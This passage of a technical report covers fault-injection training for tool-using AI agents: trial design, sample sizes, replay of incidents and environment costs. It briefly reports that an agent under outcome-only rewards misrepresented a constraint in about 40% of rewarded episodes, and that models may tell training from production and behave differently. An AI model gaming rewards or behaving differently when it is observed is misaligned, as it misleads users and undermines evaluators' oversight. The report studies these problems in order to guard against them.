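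| Similar worlds call for similar behaviour | For the same fault on different tools, but not always for combinations | Mostly argued |
| The training range contains the real world | For many visible effects, but not for every change of meaning | Argued for future changes |
| The agent can undo its mistakes | For lookups, but not for many payments and messages | Follows from what the tools do |
| The policy does not treat the simulator as a special case | Unknown | Argued |

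Fault injection can easily copy one practice from robotics. During training, Peng and colleagues gave the true friction and mass to the value function but hid them from the policy. A fault-injecting environment can likewise give the verifier its log, which shows which tools were down and whether a timed-out payment went through, while the agent has to find this out for itself.

In the drone experiment, training in random hallways also worked better than training in a faithful copy of a real one. But wall textures do not change the right direction to fly, whereas the length of an outage changes whether the agent should retry. Designers can therefore vary the wording of errors freely, but they should keep a fault's duration and side effects close to those of real tools.

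## How could transfer to production failures be measured?

All the training studies test their agents on faults that a program or a language model produced. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that Bench2Robust's failures are "simulated rather than incident-derived". Meituan's engineers analysed real noise before they designed LongCat's training, but they measured the benefit on benchmarks with simulated noise. A brief search found no field trial, deployment log or developer report that compares how agents trained with and without injected faults handle real failures.

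The closest example to such a measurement is a test by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor trains its Composer model partly on live user traffic because simulated environments do not fully match real use. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company tested this training on Composer 1.5 by serving users different versions. Agent edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Live traffic includes much besides tool failures, so these figures do not isolate the effect of practice with faults. The test does suggest that a company with enough users can compare two trained versions of an agent in production.

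### Sources of real faults

A test on real failures needs a supply of them, and every source leaves some out:

| Source | What it records well | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue trackers | Persistent faults and their causes | Brief outages, the number of calls that worked, wrong values that nobody noticed |
| Errors logged on public benchmarks | Every error message, and how many calls produced none | The tools and loads of a particular company, wrong values in valid replies |
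| Production traces | Real tools, real error rates, what the agent did next | Wrong values in valid replies |
| Incident reports | The cause, length and consequences of large outages | Small failures, and those that a provider prefers not to publish |

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) mentions another option, the benchmark MCP-Atlas, which runs its tasks against live tool servers that return real rate limits and mismatched data formats. A developer could run two agents on it today, but nobody controls which faults occur or can repeat them exactly.

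Production traces are the best source of explicit faults. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, separating the model's invalid arguments from outside provider outages, timeouts and calls the user cancelled. The cause is not always clear. For example, a text search may time out because the tool is slow or because the model wrote an inefficient query for a huge codebase. Cursor therefore calculates a normal error rate for each combination of tool and model, and raises an alert when errors greatly exceed it.

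None of these sources captures silent faults reliably, because a log records an error only if some program recognizes it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, an analysis of 255 bug reports from four agent products, reports that many of the bugs caused silent errors and that developers had no clear rule for deciding whether the output was right.

Finding silent faults requires an audit, in which reviewers compare a random sample of replies that raised no error with the authoritative record or a second source. If they checked 1,000 replies and found five wrong, the estimated rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The five wrong replies would also be realistic examples to inject. An audit cannot find errors when the company has no better source to check against.

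### Replaying later incidents

A developer could collect incidents for a year, build the fault injector from the first eight months and keep the last four for testing. Splitting the incidents at random would be worse, because messages from a single outage could end up in both sets. The developer should then train two agents from the same base model, on the same tasks and for the same number of episodes, one with faults and one without. A third agent, trained without faults but given written recovery advice, is worth including because such advice helped more than training did in Bench2Robust.

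The developer then replays the later incidents against each agent in a copy of the production system. Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck uses the live tools when an agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, but those tools may have changed since the incident. Storing a description of the fault is safer. If the description covers which tool failed, what the caller received, how long the fault lasted and whether the requested action took place, the injector can reproduce the fault whatever the agent does.

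Replay lets both agents face the same task and incident, which reduces the number of tests needed. If only the fault-trained agent succeeds in 20% of these paired runs and only the other agent succeeds in 10%, about 235 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Replay is also the safest way to look for double charges and other serious mistakes.

Replay is still a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behave differently in training than in production. He gives no measurements in that remark, but the possibility is a good reason to follow replay with a live trial.

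### Randomizing live traffic

In the live trial, software randomly assigns each new episode to one of the two agents. Both agents have to run during the same period, because if one ran in March and the other in April, a single bad outage could decide the result. Both models also have to stay frozen. Cursor produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of its model, about every five hours, so a trial that lasted weeks would otherwise compare two models that kept changing.

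The number of episodes depends on how often agents fail when a fault occurs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates among faulty episodes, the number of faulty episodes needed for each agent is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 faulty episodes per agent. If 5% of all episodes contain a fault, each agent needs about 7,700 episodes. Smaller effects and rarer faults raise the number quickly:

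| Failure rate among faulty episodes | Faulty episodes per agent | All episodes per agent, 5% faulty | All episodes per agent, 1% faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 91 | 1,820 | 9,100 |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |
| Falls from 50% to 45% | 1,562 | 31,240 | 156,200 |

The share of episodes with a tool error depends on how reliable the tools are. Heule and Katz report that Cursor raised the reliability of all its tool calls to at least 99%, and often to 99.9%. If errors were independent, about 18% of 20-call episodes would contain at least one error at 99% reliability, and about 2% would at 99.9%.

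The formula treats the episodes as independent, but one outage can affect hundreds of them. If 385 faulty episodes all came from the same afternoon, the trial would mostly measure how the agents handled that outage. The report should give the number of separate incidents as well as the number of episodes.

### Which episodes count as faulty

Comparing only the faulty episodes creates a problem, because an agent influences how many faults it meets. Exposure to faults differed widely between the frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues compared. If the fault-trained agent makes extra calls to check its work, it will meet faults in easy episodes that would have been fault-free for the other agent. These easy episodes lower its failure rate on faulty episodes, even if it recovers no better.

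Comparing all episodes avoids the problem but requires many more of them. If both agents fail in 20% of fault-free episodes, a drop in the failure rate on faulty episodes from 50% to 40% lowers the overall rate only from 21.5% to 21.0%. Detecting that difference would take about 105,000 episodes per agent instead of 7,700.

The developer has two cheaper options. One is to define exposure by something the agent does not control, such as whether the customer's request needed the order lookup when monitoring showed the lookup was down. The other is to begin every episode with the same agent and have the software randomly choose which agent continues after the first error. The second method makes the two groups comparable at the moment of the fault, but it works only for faults that software can detect. Heule and Katz warn that a model taking over a conversation has to work from a history unlike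 its training data, though that should matter less for two versions of one model than for two unrelated models.

### Measuring success, harm and cost

A live episode has no answer key. A company running a customer service agent can check later whether the order changed or the refund went out. For code, Cursor uses a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction.

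Language models are less dependable as judges of the agent's behaviour. When Kaynar and colleagues had two models classify how agents behaved, the models' agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.91 when the judges compared the final answer with a known truth. Iannillo and colleagues found another bias when their judge gave 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment to an agent that converted units from memory instead of using the conversion tool. Runs with little appropriate tool use accounted for 5% of all credit for fulfilled tasks when there were no faults, and 16% when there were. A trial scored this way could reward an agent for guessing when its tools fail.

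Harms such as duplicate payments, actions without permission and false claims of success should be counted separately. Serious harms are rare, so a trial sized to measure success rates will be too small to measure them well. If an agent made no duplicate payments in 385 episodes with faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. A cautious trial would therefore start with lookups and reversible changes, and stop early if the agent caused harm.

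A trial should record computing use, delay and staff time. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues found that recovery raised both the success rate and the number of tokens used, and they recommend evaluating the two together. The trial should also count handovers to humans, because otherwise an agent that hands over every faulty episode will look very safe.

Results should also be reported separately for each class of fault. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool errors and recovery, warns that a small overall improvement can hide a severe decline on one class. Live trials are rarely large enough to compare classes. If a class makes up a tenth of all faulty episodes, detecting the same ten-point difference within it takes about 77,000 episodes per agent, so replay is the better method.

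### Could the agent have noticed?

An agent that passes on a false value may have ignored contrary evidence or may never have seen any. *SSCBench*, a benchmark that injects false information, separates these cases. It calls a fault "adopted" if the agent treats the false information as true in a message or action, but argues that adoption alone proves only that the fault spread. To conclude that the agent relied on the false information despite contrary evidence, an evaluator must show that the evidence reached the agent before it first used that information.

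They built 120 cases from the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, 30 for each of four faults. For every case they recorded a sequence of permitted steps that would reveal the contradiction in time. Five models then produced 1,191 runs with faults, and each model attempted a faulty case only if it had solved the clean version. The main analysis uses one run per model and case:

| Injected fault | Where the contradiction appears | Runs that adopted the fault |
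| --- | --- | --- |
| The return flight has an earlier date | In the same reply, which also lists the outbound flight | 149 of 149 |
| A payment has the wrong category | In the same reply, through the payment's identifier | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has the wrong option | In the product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered | 47 of 58 |
| A flight change does not happen, but the tool reports success | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 101 of 141 |

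In the last row, 101 runs adopted the false report of success, but only 44 of them ever received the contradicting evidence. It arrived before the agent first relied on the report in 17 runs and afterwards in 27. Only those 17 runs are clear cases of an agent disregarding what it had seen.

The models differed mainly in whether they checked the reservation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. When the developers made a small change to the interface, removing a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115.

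Agents in production often fail because they don't check for evidence of a fault. A run in which the agent had no timely evidence should therefore still count as a failure if a check was possible and worthwhile. Evaluators should report how often the agent checked separately from how it used the evidence, because fault training could improve one without the other. Some production faults leave no contradictory evidence to find, as when the only source of a price is out of date. Evaluators should include these faults when measuring harm but exclude them when measuring the agent's skill.

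A score based on the agent's final message would miss some of this. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, but it had already relied on the claim, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

Reconstructing the order of events from logs is hard to automate. Even with a description of the fault, a language-model judge found the exact step of the first mistake in only 49% of the runs that adopted it. Human reviewers almost always agreed with one another. The results cover two simulated domains, and the runs with early and late evidence may differ in ways other than timing, so the adoption rates are not estimates for agents in general.

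### Other explanations for a difference

The harness can hide a fault before it reaches the model. LangChain, for example, offers a component that automatically retries failed tool calls. If each retry of a temporary fault succeeds half the time and the harness makes three, only one such fault in eight reaches the model. A trial might then find no benefit from fault training only because the harness had removed the faults the agent could handle. Developers should log each error as the tool returns it, before any automatic retry, and record separately which errors reached the model.

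The harness also affects how a model responds to the errors it does see. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the same feedback led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. They built a layer that restates an error in a new user message and adds a sentence of advice. The layer raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. The ToolMaze gains are larger than the 6.3 points that training alone added in Bench2Robust, so the effect of a harness change could easily be mistaken for a benefit of training.

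Companies tend to change the base model and the harness at the same time. Heule and Katz write that Cursor spends weeks adapting its harness to each new model, including the prompts and the format of the tools. If a company releases a fault-trained agent with a newer base model and an adapted harness, comparing it with the old agent cannot separate the effect of fault training from the effects of the other two changes. The newer base model may also have been trained on public accounts of the test incidents, so the test should use incidents that happened after both agents' training data was collected.

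Even a perfect live trial compares two particular sets of weights, and a second training run of either method might give a different result, as with Bench2Robust's single training runs. If results from repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points from training alone, and more live traffic would not reduce it. Training four agents with each method and averaging their results would halve it to 2.1 points. The eight agents could split the live traffic, so the trial would need more training but few or no additional episodes.

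## What does a fault-injecting environment cost to build and run?

The code that breaks a tool is usually the easiest part of a fault-injecting environment to build and run. Zhou and colleagues simulate a timeout in AgentRobustBench by returning one fixed line of text on the first tool call, which takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time. Chen and colleagues' injector in Bench2Robust works with any benchmark where the agent sends a tool name with arguments and gets a reply, and connecting a new benchmark takes only a small adapter.

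The main expense is adapting the rest of the environment to the fault. The tools need a shared state that stays consistent after a failure, and the agent needs another route to the goal. The verifier has to accept any valid recovery, and someone should check that the faults look realistic.

### Building the tools, routes and checks

Dong and colleagues modelled Agent-Reflex's 557 environments on heavily used tool servers from a public registry. For each environment, a research agent gathered material into a database and expanded it in three rounds, and a coding agent wrote the tools and their tests. Each environment has 60 tasks, for a total of 33,420.

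A similar method, *EnvScaler* (2026), cost about $1 per environment and $0.06 per scenario, which is a starting state with a task and its checks. At those prices, a collection the size of Agent-Reflex's would cost about $2,600. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that write training tasks, reported a much higher cost, $4.81 to $27.69 per usable task, because it includes spending on rejected tasks. At that rate, 33,420 tasks would cost between $160,000 and $925,000. The two projects produce different kinds of task, so their prices aren't directly comparable, but they show why a developer should budget for rejected work.

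Faults add another reason to reject tasks. Dong and colleagues keep a task with a fault only if a verifier can confirm a recovery, so a task that works without faults may still be rejected.

Providing alternative routes also takes work. For each domain, Bench2Robust needs a list of which tools can replace which and which paths complete a task. A shop environment with 16 tools has 240 possible substitutions, counting each direction separately. One person can review those, but 557 environments of that size would have about 134,000, so a large collection needs an automatic check.

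A verifier that checks only the final result takes few resources to build and run, but it can reward bad behaviour. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform from Uber AI Solutions and its use for customer support. When rewards depended only on the outcome, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward. The platform therefore also checks for unwanted side effects and for claims that the tools' replies do not support.

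Two of the platform's other measures would penalize an agent that sensibly retries after an injected timeout. One lowers the reward as the share of calls that return errors rises, and the other lowers it when the agent takes more steps than the reference solution. The designer would have to leave injected errors out of the error count and allow extra steps for recovery. The platform's penalty for redundant calls needs no change, because it applies only when an identical earlier call succeeded.

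Checking faults for realism still requires people. Arora and colleagues plan to have experts review environments for realism and solvability, but have not yet added this step. If a reviewer took three minutes per task and cost $50 an hour, reviewing all 33,420 tasks would take about 1,670 hours and cost about $84,000. Reviewing a random 5% sample would cost about $4,200 and should reveal any common problem.

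### Saving, copying and replaying episodes

A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment's state. Agent-Reflex needs snapshots to return to the moment before an agent's first mistake, and they also make practice with faults cheaper. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox (an isolated space where an agent can run programs) that saves and restores its state in milliseconds. It saves while the agent waits for the language model's next response, which adds almost no delay.

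DeltaBox can also start many copies from one snapshot. Suppose an episode has 14 tool calls and the fault occurs on the ninth. Eight separate attempts would need 112 calls. If the attempts share the first eight calls and then split, they need only 56, and all eight face the same fault in the same situation. But the agent learns little from the shared calls, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group and the updates to those calls roughly cancel. Copying is therefore more useful for training an agent to recover from faults than to plan a whole task.

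The snapshot has to include the injector's state as well as the database. Bench2Robust allows at most two random faults in a row on one tool. If the software restored the database but reset the injector's count, the agent could face a third in a row. The snapshot must also keep any request that is still in progress, or a delayed payment would disappear.

Replay from a seed is more reliable if the injector calculates each fault decision from the seed, the tool's name and the number of times the agent has called that tool. If the seed makes the second call to the order-lookup tool fail, that call fails in every attempt, however many product searches come before it. When the injector draws all its random numbers from one sequence instead, one extra search changes every later fault.

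Parallel attempts also have to be isolated from one another. Uber's platform runs each attempt in its own container, a sealed-off copy of the software, so that changes in one cannot affect another. Isolation is especially important when faults are injected. If attempts shared a tool, an outage meant for some of them would also hit the fault-free ones, and one agent's retries could use up another's rate limit.

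### Simulated time

A real timeout makes the agent wait, and expensive hardware may sit idle meanwhile. Suppose 6% of calls time out, as in Bench2Robust, and each timeout takes 30 seconds. In a batch of 1,024 faulty episodes with 14 calls each, the average episode would wait about 25 seconds. The longest wait would probably be two and a half minutes, from five timeouts. If every training step had to wait for its slowest episode, a run of 100 steps would lose about four hours. With a ten-minute outage in each batch, it could lose about 17 hours. Training systems that start new episodes while slow ones finish would lose less time.

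The injector can avoid the wait by returning the timeout message immediately and moving a simulated clock forward by 30 seconds. Everything that depends on time must use the same clock, including the end of an outage, the expiry of a login and the dates in the database.

The agent also needs a way to wait, such as a tool that moves the clock forward. Otherwise it cannot learn that retrying after a minute may work when retrying immediately does not.

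### Executable, simulated and live tools

A developer can run real code on a database, have a language model invent the tools' replies, or connect the agent to live services:

| Construction | Cost to build | Cost to run | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executable tools with a database | Highest, though language models can do much of the work | Very low per call | Consistent state, but only the behaviour that someone programmed |
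| Language model as the tools | Low | One model call per tool call | Varied replies that may contradict each other |
| Live services | Low if the services already exist | Fees, delays and possible harm | Real behaviour, but no control over faults |

In their survey of environment engineering, Li and colleagues cite cost, safety and privacy as reasons to avoid training on real services, and note that the conditions on those services cannot be reproduced. Guo and colleagues add that real interactions are slow and hard to run in parallel, which is why GenEnv uses a language model as the environment.

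Simulated tools can be very cheap if the developer only needs examples for the agent to imitate. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.015 per conversation, including rejected ones, or $75 for 5,000.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the simulator has to answer every call in every attempt. A run the size of NoisyAgent's would involve 0.5 to 2 million tool calls. If the simulator read 5,000 tokens and wrote 300 for each call, it would cost $500 to $2,000 per run at the prices in that paper ($0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written). Simulating two to six runs would cost as much as the executable collection at EnvScaler's prices.

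In Dong and colleagues' comparison of small models, those trained with executable tools scored higher than those trained with simulated or recorded ones. On five benchmarks with working tools, the models trained with EnvScaler and Agent-World, which both use executable environments, averaged 50.9 and 53.6. A model trained with simulated tools averaged 30.2 and one trained on recordings from live tool servers averaged 32.6, both below the untrained Qwen3-8B's 40.2. On τ²-bench, however, the simulator-trained model beat the untrained one by 31.8 to 26.2. The comparison is only weak evidence about the three types of environment, because the methods also differ in their data and training.

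A mixture like NoisyAgent's is often the best choice for fault injection, where the tools run on a real database and a language model only alters some of their replies.

### What a training run costs

Faults make episodes longer. In NoisyAgent's tests on retail tasks, the untrained model made 13.9 tool calls per episode with noise and 7.1 without. If half the attempts are noisy, the average is 10.5 calls, 48% more than in clean training.

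That figure is for the start of training, before the agent has learned to handle noise. The table also compares models at the end of training, when the clean-trained model works in clean episodes and the noise-trained model works in an equal mixture. Generated tokens include the model's reasoning and its messages.

| Average per episode | Clean episodes | Half of the episodes noisy | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
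| Tool calls, before training | 7.1 | 10.5 | 48% |
| Tool calls, after training | 7.4 | 9.1 | 22% |
| Generated tokens, before training | 9,022 | 10,967 | 22% |
| Generated tokens, after training | 9,247 | 13,335 | 44% |

Training with noise reduces the number of extra calls, but the model also writes much longer messages to the user. Generating text usually takes more computing power than running a database tool, so token counts are a better measure of cost than call counts. Because NoisyAgent's share of noisy attempts starts at zero, its average over a run is below 50%. With an average of 25%, the untrained model's calls would rise by 24% instead of 48%.

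Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of NoisyAgent on 32 H800 processors and the 32-billion-parameter version on 64. A run took three to five days, or 2,300 to 3,800 processor-hours for the smaller model. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), a paper on agents that learn while in use, assumes a price of $2 an hour for the H20. At that price, the smaller model's run would cost $4,600 to $7,700, but the actual cost was probably higher because the H800 is more powerful than the H20.

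The run included about 51,000 or 205,000 attempts, depending on which of the paper's two batch sizes is right, and each attempt cost 2 to 15 cents. A group of attempts at one task therefore costs roughly $1.40 to $4.80, far more than the six cents EnvScaler spends to generate a scenario. Solving also cost more than design in *Environment Duels* (2026), an experiment in which nine language models designed and solved environments. Solving took 85% of an estimated $5,400 in model costs, and design, including checks and repairs, took the rest. But construction is not always a minor expense, since the project also spent about $4,000 on 200 environments for reinforcement learning, or $20 each.

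NoisyAgent's running costs also include the models that play the user, judge the results and alter the tool replies. Training without injected faults would still need a simulated user and a judge, so only altering the replies is an extra cost of fault injection.

The 72-billion-parameter model that alters the replies can add a lot of computation. Suppose it rewrites 40% of the 13.9 replies in a noisy episode and writes 300 tokens each time, or about 1,700 in total. Each of its tokens takes about nine times as much computation as one from the 8-billion-parameter agent, so it would use as much computation as 15,000 agent tokens. That is more than the 12,900 tokens the untrained agent generates in the same episode. Using fixed templates for ordinary errors would avoid most of this computation, because the large model would write only misleading or incomplete data.

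Agent-Reflex's largest expense may come before reinforcement learning. Collecting its recovery rules took about 300,000 episodes, since nine models each attempted all 33,420 tasks.

### What developers pay for environments

AI companies also buy environments from outside suppliers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counts more than 35 new companies that sell them. The firm reports that copies of websites for training often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 200 would cost about $4 million. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

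These prices are for environments in general and do not show how much fault injection adds. A copy of a shop's website could cost $20,000 with no injected errors. Adding a timeout should be cheap, but adding a second working route through the checkout might not be.

Suppliers argue that good environments are worth the price because training on them costs so much. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that the compute for each task will soon cost a few thousand dollars. It bases this on Grok 4, an older model that cost $15 per million output tokens, and on advanced tasks that took about 100,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, one attempt costs $1.50, and 320 attempts at the same task cost $480. If attempts became five times longer, as Mechanize expects within a year, the total would be $2,400.

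Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this argument. Its figures also don't fit small research models, whose attempts may cost only a few cents. The logic still applies to faults. If a company spends $2,400 on attempts at a task, it makes sense to pay an expert $50 to confirm that the injected fault leaves a fair way to succeed.

### Cheaper ways to handle faults

Training is the most expensive response to unreliable tools, and the alternatives cover many of the same failures:

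| Approach | Cost to set up | Continuing cost | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic retries in the harness | A few lines of code | Small, since they run only after an error | Unsafe for payments without idempotency keys |
| Recovery advice in the prompt | An afternoon of writing for one set of tools | Extra text in every model call | The model may ignore it |
| Repair of the tool | From one corrected message to a redesign | Ordinary maintenance | Only the tool's owner can do it |
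| Training with faults | Environments plus thousands of dollars of computation | Training again for each new base model | Uncertain benefit for unfamiliar faults |

Automatic retries can save money because the language model doesn't have to process the error and generate another call when the harness repeats a failed lookup. Under noise, NoisyAgent's untrained model made nearly seven extra calls per episode. Ordinary code could have handled at least some of them, though retries can't correct wrong data.

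Putting advice in the prompt is the obvious next step, because in Bench2Robust it helped more than training did, but its cost grows with use. If 500 tokens of advice appear in each of 20 model calls, the model reads 10,000 extra tokens per episode. At $0.40 per million tokens, the rate *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* gives for GPT-5-mini, that adds $0.004 per episode. After one to two million episodes, the advice would cost as much as NoisyAgent's smaller training run. A company that expects to run fewer episodes has little financial reason to prefer training.

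Caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of repeated text, would delay that point. In *AutoDataBench*, one agent's cache failed and its bill came to $747, but it would have been $168 with a typical rate of cache use.

Having the agent write its own advice is less promising. In Reflexion, a model criticizes its failed attempts and reads the criticism before trying again. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this raised Qwen3-8B's score on AgentNoiseBench by only 1.4 points, while Agent-Reflex raised it by 16.8. Dong and colleagues explain that the model that failed also writes the criticism, and it may have seen nothing that contradicts a plausible but wrong tool reply.

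Such methods are not always cheap either. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* compared costs on two benchmarks without injected faults:

| Method | Web tasks | Household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified agent | $23.80 | $43.60 |
| Reflexion | $25.50 | $78.40 |
| Memory of earlier episodes | $32.80 | $188.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | $59.60 | $24.40 |
| Reinforcement learning during testing | $76.00 | $108.00 |

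The table makes the two training methods look cheaper than they are because their figures leave out the cost of running their local models in the tests. It does show that a growing memory can quickly become expensive.

When the developer owns the tool, repairing it is the best value, because every agent benefits and the repair still works after the model is replaced. In Li's tests of duplicate payments, having the tool accept idempotency keys prevented most duplicates without any training. Improving error messages costs even less. A bad message has to be corrected only once, but an agent that learns to work around it has to learn again when the company changes its base model.
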